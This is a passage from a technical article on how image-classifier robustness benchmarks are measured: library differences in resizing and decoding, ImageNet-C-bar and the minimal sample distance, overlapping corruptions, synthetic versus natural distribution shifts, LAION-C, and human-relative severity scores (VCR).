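The interpolation method is the rule for calculating the pixels of a resized image. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, and bicubic interpolation does the same over a larger area. But libraries implement the same method differently. Pillow widens the area it averages in proportion to how much it shrinks the image. In 2021, Parmar and colleagues found that the default functions in OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch kept the area fixed, so they skipped pixels when shrinking an image a lot. This turned fine detail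 into false patterns, an effect called aliasing.

"On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation" compares several functions for shrinking the same face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels. Measured against Pillow's bicubic version, Pillow's bilinear function gave an FID of 0.64, PyTorch's bilinear function gave 4.36, and nearest-neighbour gave 7.43, where a lower FID means a closer match. The library therefore mattered more than the choice between bilinear and bicubic. The resizing function could also change which generator had the best FID.

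Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, found similar effects for classifiers on undamaged photographs. They trained copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in how the program resized the training images, and tested each copy with several resizing functions.

| Resizing in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest-neighbour |
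|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 74.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| A random choice among six functions | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.9% |

The copy trained on bilinear images is 1.7 points ahead of the one trained on nearest-neighbour images with Pillow's bilinear function, but 3.8 points behind with nearest-neighbour resizing. Training on a random choice of functions nearly removes this dependence on the resizing function.

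The choice of resizing method can also determine whether a robustness method appears to help. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had undergone very mild adversarial training. With Pillow's bilinear resizing, the ordinary network scored slightly higher, 75.6% against 75.5%. With nearest-neighbour resizing, it scored one percentage point lower, 70.6% against 71.6%.

### Decoders and deployment software

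A program must also decode a JPEG file into pixels, which means reversing the discrete cosine transform. Some libraries use a faster, approximate calculation, so the same file can give slightly different pixels. According to Wang and colleagues, the differences are at most one step on the 0–255 scale. For a pretrained ResNet-50, the decoders in Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg gave accuracies within 0.03 points of each other. Accuracy with NVIDIA's DALI library differed from these by 0.7 points, and by 2.0 points on a small network, MobileNetV2-0.5.

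In another of their experiments, FFmpeg did matter, and it reversed the ranking of two ResNet-50s. The one trained on images decoded by Pillow scored 76.4% when tested with Pillow and 75.3% with FFmpeg. The one trained on images decoded by FFmpeg scored 75.7% with Pillow and 76.3% with FFmpeg.

*SysNoise* (2023) tested 26 image classifiers on undamaged photographs after changing the software between training and use. The study varied the decoder, the resizing function, the colour format, the numerical precision and a rounding rule inside some networks. Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.0 percentage points. ResNet-50 fell from 76.4% to about 72.4%, below the 73.6% that the smaller ResNet-34 reached with its original software.

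These losses can distort a robustness score. If a tester takes a network's clean accuracy from a publication but measures its corrupted accuracy with different software, the gap between the two includes the effect of the software. Test-time adaptation did not solve the problem. With TENT, ResNet-50's average loss from a changed decoder grew from 1.0 point to 4.8. *SysNoise* suggests that the differences are too small to justify adaptation.

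### Reused parameters and rewritten functions

In YAMLE, the parameters for JPEG compression depend on image size, as do those for Gaussian noise. Quality 25 is level 5 for 64-pixel images but level 1 for larger ones, so a tester who applies the larger-image settings to 64-pixel images starts at the strongest level intended for them. On very large images, a fixed blur radius has a much milder effect. Defocus blur at level 5 has a radius of 10 pixels, which is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 1% of a 1,024-pixel one.

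Developers also replace functions that are slow or hard to install. The original motion blur needs ImageMagick and its Python binding, Wand. According to its PyPI page, the package imagecorruptions drops both and includes a motion blur rewritten in Python. YAMLE also avoids Wand, and it has a faster version of frosted glass blur. The original glass blur moves pixels one at a time, so a colour that has just moved can move again. YAMLE moves them all at once, which produces a different image even with the same parameters.

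Its frost function has separate settings for images wider than 64 pixels but stops with an error on them. A tester may therefore average over 14 corruptions instead of 15, which can change a ranking.

Some differences between implementations have little effect. The imgaug library, which wraps imagecorruptions, always returns pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most of YAMLE's functions return fractions. Parmar and colleagues tested this kind of rounding on its own and found that it changed FID by less than 0.01.

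### Random seeds

YAMLE's corruption functions don't set a seed, the starting value that lets a program reproduce the same random numbers, so the corrupted images differ from run to run. This matters little on a large test set. Suppose new noise changes whether the model is right on 10% of the images, and changes in either direction are equally likely. Chance would typically move the accuracy by about 0.14 points on 50,000 images, but by about 1.4 points on 500 images, enough to reverse a close comparison.

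The seed used in training can matter more. *Suppress and Diversify* reports eight ResNet-18 runs trained with its robustness method, differing only in seed. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight runs beat the ordinary network's 32.9%, so the seed didn't affect the conclusion that the method helps. But the seed would decide whether the method beat a rival with a single score of 36%, since seven of the eight runs scored below that and one scored above it.

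### What to publish with a score

The surest way to let others reproduce a score is to publish the perturbed images in a lossless format, such as PNG or a raw array. Wang and colleagues saved their images as raw arrays after decoding and resizing, so anyone who downloads them skips both steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C as raw arrays, so it lacks the extra JPEG damage of ImageNet-C. File size makes this harder for larger benchmarks. All 75 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation set would take up about 560 gigabytes as raw arrays at 224 × 224 pixels.

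A tester who can't publish the images needs to publish the code that made them, with the version of every library and the random seeds. The description should give the order of decoding, resizing, cropping and corrupting, each interpolation method and its library, and the parameter values for each severity level, because "bilinear" or "level 3" alone is ambiguous. It should also state whether every corruption ran. The tester should measure clean and corrupted accuracy with the same software, and train each network several times if the differences between methods are small.

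Scores on compressed files and scores on images corrupted in memory should be listed in separate columns. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie applied every corruption in memory, and they warn that this can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. Their ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1% on the ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with about 61% for Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 on the released files. Mintun and colleagues trained their own network, so compression may explain only part of that gap. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by testing models on both versions of each corruption and listing the results separately.

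## ImageNet-C-bar: scores on a different set of corruptions

ImageNet-C measures how a network copes with unfamiliar corruptions only if the network has not trained on something similar. Developers usually keep the fifteen test corruptions out of their training images, and Mintun and colleagues examined whether that is enough. In a first experiment, they trained several networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a single kind of alteration for each network, and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had seen. The networks trained on geometric changes clearly beat a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better than it. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each photograph, and a photograph overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

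Many of the large improvements on ImageNet-C came from data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of images. If the altered copies resemble the test corruptions, those improvements may not carry over to other kinds of damage. Mintun and colleagues therefore needed a way to measure the resemblance and a second benchmark of corruptions unlike the original fifteen. They named the benchmark ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, or ImageNet-C-bar.

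### Measuring how alike two transformations are

Before an image classifier picks a label, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features. Mintun and colleagues take these from the last hidden layer of a classifier trained with only routine augmentation. To place a transformation *t* in this feature space, they compute the features of a picture with and without the transformation, subtract one from the other, and average the result over a fixed random sample of pictures:

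$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image from the sample $\mathbb{D}_S$ and $\hat f(x)$ is its list of features. Two transformations are close if they change the features in the same way, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme draws a new random transformation for each training image, so it covers many points in this space. The distance between a scheme's average point and a corruption's average point is therefore a poor measure of their similarity when the scheme is varied. Suppose the space had two dimensions, with impulse noise at (4, 0) and motion blur at (0, 3). A scheme that blurs 90% of its images and adds impulse noise to the other 10% has its average at (0.4, 2.7). That is 4.5 units from impulse noise, almost as far as the 5 units for pure motion blur, even though the network trains on impulse noise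 in one image out of ten.

Mintun and colleagues tried such mixtures, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. Networks can learn from rare examples, so what matters is how close the scheme ever comes to the corruption. They call this the Minimal Sample Distance, or MSD:

$$\text{MSD}=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\bar f_{\text{corr}}\right\|$$

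Here *A* is a finite set of transformations drawn from the augmentation scheme, and $\bar f_{\text{corr}}$ is the average point of the corruption. The formula gives the distance from that average to the nearest transformation in *A*. In the two-dimensional example, this distance is close to zero.

To test whether MSD predicts error, they built 512 augmentation schemes from all combinations of nine common image edits, trained a network with each, and compared MSD with the error on CIFAR-10-C. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when MSD and error put the schemes in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was only 0.27 to 0.35 for brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation, so MSD is a weak predictor of error on those three.

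### Choosing ten corruptions out of thirty

Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. Each had ten strengths, all mild enough for a person to recognise the picture. Stronger corruptions usually lie farther from those in ImageNet-C, so a search for the most distant ones would probably have returned the strongest. They therefore considered only sets of ten corruptions, at five levels each, on which the baseline network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.

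Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 such sets. A set's score was the average distance from each of its new corruptions to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption. They then ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each typically added to the score, repeated the whole search five times, and kept the top ten. These include a checkerboard of blanked-out squares, plasma noise, concentric waves and sparkles. The team fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they could not pick corruptions on which a particular method would do badly.

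### How the scores changed

The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 trained with several kinds of augmentation. AutoAugment uses combinations of edits that an algorithm chose to improve accuracy on clean images. Stylized-ImageNet redraws photographs in the styles of artworks, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. AugMix blends chains of simple edits, and ANT adds noise from a second network trained to make the classifier fail. DeepAugment passes images through a deliberately damaged image-processing network.

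| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C | Gain over baseline, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
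| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 0.9 on ImageNet-C-bar. The 0.9-point gap is small but larger than the standard deviations between training runs, which were 0.3 and 0.4 points. The ranking of the two methods also reverses on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Patch Gaussian and AugMix tie on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions, compared with an eighth for Patch Gaussian.

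The augmented networks' losses on ImageNet-C-bar probably come from training on images that resemble the old corruptions, rather than from the new corruptions leaving less room for improvement. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra training data, and these did about as well on the new set as on the old one. Three had error rates 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had rates 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

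MSD does not explain every row. The textures of Stylized-ImageNet look like none of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet training on it lost two thirds of its gain on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps against corruptions that damage fine detail, which are less common in the new set.

The gains that remained were also uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points but left one of the two sparkle corruptions at 74%, though the published tables disagree about which one. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment would have an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. Mintun and colleagues chose to exclude these two corruptions after seeing the results, and dropping a method's best cases always makes it look worse. Even so, a benchmark of ten corruptions is fragile if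 two of them supply the whole gain. Blue noise alone accounts for about three quarters of Patch Gaussian's gain.

Blue noise is also the weakest choice in the selection. It resembles impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their feature space may overstate the distance between the two. If so, scores on the new benchmark still overstate the robustness of methods that train on noise.

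Varied augmentation schemes generally kept more of their gains on ImageNet-C-bar, and adding augmentations aimed at other kinds of corruption reduces performance on the original kind only slightly. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, training only on the AugMix augmentations closest to the test corruptions was about one point better than ordinary AugMix, while training only on the most distant ones was about five points worse.

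### Corruptions that overlap

Patch Gaussian's high score on ImageNet-C also reflects what the benchmark counts. Three of its fifteen corruptions are noises, and a network that learns to ignore one noise usually ignores the others. In 2021 a team from Grenoble and the company Atos proposed a measure of such overlap in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. They train three copies of a network, one on clean images (std), one with corruption $c_1$ added to its training images ($m_1$), and one with $c_2$ added ($m_2$). Writing $R_c^m$ for the accuracy of network *m* under corruption *c* divided by its clean accuracy, the overlapping score is

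$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction divides the robustness to $c_2$ gained by training on $c_1$ by the robustness gained by training on $c_2$ itself. The second swaps the two corruptions. Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 60% of its accuracy under blur, the noise-trained one 70% and the blur-trained one 85%. Training on noise then gains 10 points and training on blur gains 25, so the first fraction is 0.4. If the second is 0.25, the score is their average, 0.325. Two identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one adds no robustness to the other.

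In ImageNet-C, corruptions that damage texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap heavily. The team split the benchmark into the eight corruptions with the most overlap and the other seven. Training with ANT lowered ResNet-50's average Corruption Error by 21 points on the eight but by only 5 on the seven. They also found that two other corruptions, a single-colour border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it, overlap with none of the fifteen. DeepAugment, the best of their four robust networks on the eight texture-damaging corruptions, raised the Corruption Error from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on squares.

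Overlapping corruptions give extra weight to one ability, which can change which method scores best. Suppose a benchmark contains three types of noise and fog. Method X cuts the error by 20 points on each noise but doesn't help with fog, while method Y cuts it by 12 points on all four corruptions. X has the larger average reduction, at 15 points to Y's 12. If the benchmark had only one type of noise, X's average would fall to 10 points and Y would score better.

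Overlap also means a long list of corruptions can provide little independent evidence. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores. They then measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. If *n* scores have equal variance and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has the same variance as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent scores. Eight corruptions with a correlation of 0.67 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and eight with a correlation of 0.10 to about 4.7.

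The remedy is to draw corruptions equally from many categories. Laugros and colleagues generated thousands of random benchmarks and compared the networks' losses on each with their losses on five sets of unaltered pictures, such as drawings, or objects photographed from odd angles. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six categories. Balanced benchmarks of eighteen corruptions reached 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the better of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. These differences are modest for a sample of 21 networks. On one of the five sets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had correlations above 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the balanced benchmarks, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

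Family names are a poor guide to which corruptions overlap. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting networks, compares model rankings under each pair of corruptions. The median rank correlation was 0.66 within families and 0.51 between them, but the highest, 0.94, was between lens flare and haze, which belong to different families. *CrowdCC* still keeps such pairs separate because a developer fixing a fault needs to know whether flare or haze caused it. A tester can keep that detail and avoid double counting by reporting every corruption and giving overlapping ones a shared weight in the average.

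### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes

A balanced set of synthetic corruptions still matters to users only if it says something about pictures that nobody has altered. Researchers disagreed sharply about this in 2020 and 2021. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Rohan Taori and colleagues, compares 204 networks on synthetic and natural test sets. One natural set is ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs that its makers gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Networks make more errors on it, and 78 ordinary networks fall almost exactly on a curve that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the distance above that curve:

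$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of network *f* on the original and the new set, and β is the curve. If ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on ImageNet score 70% on the new set, a network that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Relative mCE is also meant to remove the influence of clean accuracy, but it subtracts the clean error, whereas effective robustness uses a curve based on the accuracies of ordinary networks.

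Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Most robust training methods gave no benefit on the natural sets. The main exception was training on far more data, but even the best such network only narrowed its drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on the natural sets better than the average across corruptions did, but training on these two did not make networks much more robust on those sets.

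Hendrycks and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using different images. They collected real blurry photographs, on which networks ranked much as they did on simulated blur. They also collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Because neither method trains on such renditions, the researchers called the result a resounding validation of synthetic benchmarks.

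Other data from Hendrycks and colleagues support Taori's side. They trained a network to recognise types of business from photographs of North American storefronts, and its error rose from 27.2% on North American storefronts to 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the error on French storefronts to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographed from new angles or at new sizes, augmentation helped no more than its effect on ordinary test images would predict. In reply, Taori and colleagues agreed that DeepAugment with AugMix has substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 11.2 points, but added that networks trained on much larger datasets reached up to 29.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues answered that the Instagram pictures used to train some of those networks include many drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R may not be a new kind of data for those networks.

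Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over from a synthetic corruption to a natural change if the two are similar in feature space. This would explain both sets of results, because the two groups had used different natural changes. Simulated blur resembles real blur, and heavy distortion of texture has something in common with embroidery, but neither corruption resembles a French shopfront. They did not test this explanation on real photographs, so it remained a hypothesis.

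The choice of measure also matters. Laugros and colleagues found a correlation above 0.85 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori found 0.24. Laugros and colleagues compared each network's raw loss of accuracy, which on ImageNetV2 is almost determined by clean accuracy. Much of the higher correlation may therefore arise because the losses on both benchmarks depend on clean accuracy.

Later studies mostly support the hypothesis, though similarity to a person and similarity to a network can differ. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on simulated corruptions with their scores on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night. The overall correlation was 0.76, and it was 0.87 for snow, although the simulated snow looks unlike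 the real thing. Scores on real fog had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on simulated fog, but 0.68 with scores on simulated frost. The correlation between brightening and night was 0.27. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but they used raw scores, so part of the overall correlation may only reflect that better networks score higher on everything.

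For a developer choosing between two systems, the ranking matters more than the correlation. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared systems that estimate a moving camera's path from its video. Under simple image filters, DPVO had a smaller error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 settings. When the simulation accounted for scene depth, so that distant objects vanished into the fog first, DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 settings.

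Thomas and colleagues then checked simulations that combined two effects against real recordings. DROID-SLAM led by 18.0 metres in simulated rain and by 16.4 metres in real rain. The winner was also the same in simulated fog and on a real winter morning. In simulated evening light DROID-SLAM led by 5.5 metres, but in the real evening DPVO led by 10.9 metres. Each condition had only one recording, on a different route from the simulations, so these are only three cases. They still show that a plausible simulation can give the wrong winner.

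Synthetic corruptions can also help identify the individual images on which a network will fail. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, took images that 44 classifiers recognised when clean, and ranked them by the average probability each classifier gave the correct label under nine corruptions. They compared this ranking with results on the same images photographed again from a screen or a printout. The fifth of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. A random fifth would contain 20%, and a ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%. A team with a small budget for physical tests can therefore use synthetic results to decide which images to photograph, even if it doubts that they are a good measure of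 overall robustness.

### Does a held-out set solve the problem?

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples. ImageNet-C has only fifteen corruptions, so developers who adjust their methods against them for years will overfit to them, whether they mean to or not. The standard solution is to tune on one set of corruptions and keep a dissimilar set for the final test.

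Current work often trains or tunes on one set of corruptions and tests on another that has different names but similar corruptions. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tunes rival methods on the four spare corruptions of CIFAR-100-C and tests them on the main fifteen. *BIRD* (2025) trains teacher networks on the main corruptions and tests their students on the four spares to measure general robustness. But the spares include a noise and a blur, and the main set has three noises and four blurs. Mintun and colleagues warn that the spares are too similar to the test corruptions for this purpose. The spares can catch a method that has memorised one exact corruption, but they are a weak test of whether robustness extends to new kinds of corruption.

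Choosing dissimilar corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues did, is better, but the result still differs from an ordinary machine-learning test set. Such a set is a random sample of the cases a network is meant to handle, so its error rate estimates the error rate on the rest. Nobody has a list of all possible corruptions to sample from, and Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose the ones farthest from ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian's 56.6% error on ImageNet-C-bar is good evidence that the method's gain is narrow, but it does not estimate the error on a third set. The effect of dropping two corruptions shows how much such a figure could change.

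A held-out set also becomes less useful over time. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has happened to ImageNet-C without anyone training on it deliberately. Networks now learn from huge web image collections, such as LAION, which already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance between ImageNet-C and LAION is about 40. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions with a distance of about 70 from LAION, including a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, bent vertical lines and a layer of stickers.

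Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a large network on training photographs with these six distortions, to check that the pictures were still recognisable. Its average accuracy on them rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 0.6 points. The distorted pictures therefore hold enough information to identify the objects. The result also shows that a developer can gain some 30 points by training on LAION-C, and that gain would not be evidence of robustness to other distortions. They ask others not to train on it but, as with ImageNet-C in 2019, they have to trust developers to comply.

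Li and colleagues wanted distortions that hardly ever occur, even on the web, so cameras in use will hardly ever produce them either. A high score on mosaics is evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar distortions, which ImageNet-C can no longer show for networks trained on web pictures. But a carmaker worried about fog would learn more from a few hundred labelled photographs of real fog than from that score.

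## Grading severity by what people can see

A severity level in ImageNet-C is a program setting, and the same setting can affect two photographs differently. If a brightness level adds 90 to every pixel value, it can push both the door and its lettering in a sunlit photograph of a white van to the limit of 255, so the lettering disappears. In a photograph of the same van at dusk, where no value is above 100, nothing reaches the limit and the van becomes easier to see.

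The levels can also be out of order. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* measures the strength of each ImageNet-C level with LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Identical images score 0. Colour saturation scores 0.112 at level 1, 0.187 at level 2 and only 0.083 at level 3, because the first two levels reduce saturation and the later ones increase it. JPEG compression at level 5 scores 0.416, about the same as Gaussian noise at level 2.

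Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, grade each corrupted image by how much visual information it has lost. They call the resulting score visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR).

### Measuring visual change

Their measure builds on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an older image-quality score that compares a corrupted image with its original. VIF splits both images into patterns of coarse and fine detail. It treats any damage as a mixture of two effects, a weakening of those patterns and added noise, and it treats human vision as a further source of noise. For one patch of the image, the score is roughly

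$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g^2\sigma^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)}{\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}$$

Here σ² is the strength of the detail in the original, *g* is the factor by which the corruption weakens that detail, σ<sub>v</sub>² is the noise the corruption adds, and σ<sub>n</sub>² is the noise of the viewer's own visual system. The denominator represents the information a person could take from the original patch, and the numerator represents what they could take from the corrupted one. The full score sums the numerator and denominator separately over all patches and sizes of detail, then divides.

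Suppose σ² is 126 and σ<sub>n</sub>² is 2. The lower half is then log₂ 64, or 6. Noise with a strength of 16 makes the upper half log₂ 8, or 3, so VIF is 0.5. If the corruption instead doubles the contrast without adding noise, VIF is about 1.33, since the detail is now easier to see than in the original. Shen and colleagues define visual change as

$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\ 1-\text{VIF})$$

Visual change runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for the loss of all visual information. The noisy patch has a visual change of 0.5, and the patch with more contrast has 0. The formula also distinguishes the two vans, because adding 90 to the dusk photograph shifts every value equally and keeps the detail, while adding 90 to the sunlit one removes all detail from the lettering, so *g* falls to 0 there.

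### Accuracy at every degree of damage

VCR is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change from 0 to 1 counts equally:

$$\mathcal{R}_a=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)}\Big[\mathbb{P}\big(f(x')=f^*(x)\ \big|\ \Delta_v(x,x')=v\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *x′* is its corrupted copy, *f* is the network and *f\** gives the correct label. Replacing *f\**(*x*) with *f*(*x*) makes the score measure average prediction consistency.

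To estimate the score, the program repeatedly picks a random photograph and corrupts it, choosing the corruption's parameter value uniformly from its full range. It measures the visual change in each image and sorts the images into 40 bins by that amount. After 50,000 images, it computes the network's accuracy in each well-filled bin and fits a smooth curve through these points. The curve starts at the network's clean accuracy and can only fall as visual change increases. The score is the area under this curve, which weights equal ranges of visual change equally, so a bin with many images has no more influence than a bin with few.

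The invented figures below show accuracy at five points for two networks and for people.

| Visual change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 78% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 60.8% |
| Network B | 70% | 69% | 66% | 56% | 20% | 59.0% |
| People | 95% | 94% | 92% | 80% | 10% | 79.6% |

With linear interpolation between the points, network A scores 1.8 points higher than network B. If the visual changes in the test images were instead spread evenly above 0.5, A would average 45.0% and B 49.5%.

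Two further scores compare a network with people. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index is 1 minus the fraction of the area under the human curve that lies above the network's curve. Network A gets 0.76, and a network that people never beat would get 1. The Model Robustness Superiority Index is the fraction of the area under the network's curve that lies above the human curve. Network B gets about 0.006, because it beats people only when almost nothing is visible.

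### What 7,718 people could recognise

Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and tested 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose one of 16 categories. The short exposure limits how long the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes it once. No participant saw the same photograph twice. The study collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals.

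No network matched human accuracy across the whole range for any corruption, and the gap was largest for blurs. On Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the visual change passed 0.85. Those three also had higher prediction consistency than people over the whole range.

Networks do better in more recent results. Li and colleagues, who designed the six artificial distortions in LAION-C, tested 19 people in a dark laboratory over 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best networks roughly matched the best participant on mosaics, glitches and bent vertical lines, although people still did better at the strongest level of bent lines. On stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard, the best networks were far ahead. Hurried viewing does not explain this lead, because people had more than ten times as long to look as in the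 2024 study. LAION-C does not include blur, however, so it cannot show whether the gap on blur, the largest in the 2024 study, has closed.

### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Coverage of a severity grid is the share of the range of visual change in which the test has enough images. Shen and colleagues divided this range into bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

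| Corruption | ImageNet-C | VCR test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption as the VCR test set, but they cluster because they come from five fixed severity levels. Its defocus blur has no images with a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8, and its Gaussian noise has almost none below 0.5. The VCR test set also has gaps, mostly for shot and impulse noise. Damage from these corruptions grows so fast with the parameter that sampling the parameter uniformly rarely produces a mildly corrupted image, so the fitted curve has to be interpolated between the clean accuracy and the more damaged images.

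Leaving out mild noise changes how networks rank. SIN is a ResNet-50 trained only on the artwork textures of Stylized-ImageNet, while SIN_IN_IN also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN does better on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but SIN_IN_IN has the higher VCR. The likely reason, as in the invented example, is that SIN_IN_IN does better on mild damage, which ImageNet-C's noise levels hardly include. Two versions of NoisyMix have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer one has the higher VCR.

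Fine-tuning on images from the wider range also helps. After a few rounds of training on about 12,000 such images, a standard ResNet-50's VCR on glass blur rose from 0.468 to 0.647. The training images had the same kind of blur as the test images, so the gain is little evidence that fine-tuning helps with new corruptions.

### Noises that look alike to people

The human accuracy curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise were so close that their confidence intervals overlapped. The same was true of plain, median, Gaussian, glass and defocus blur, but not motion blur. If people respond similarly to every corruption in a group, a tester can collect human answers for one and reuse them for the others. To find such groups quickly, Shen and colleagues suggest showing people pairs of images and asking whether the corruption is the same. They estimate that this cuts viewing time from about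 five and a half hours to five minutes.

Most networks came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. The networks did better on uniform noise only under heavy damage, above a visual change of 0.8. Below that, their curves for the two noises did not differ significantly. A tester who has human data only for Gaussian noise can therefore reuse it for uniform noise, but must run the network on both.

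### Where visual change falls short

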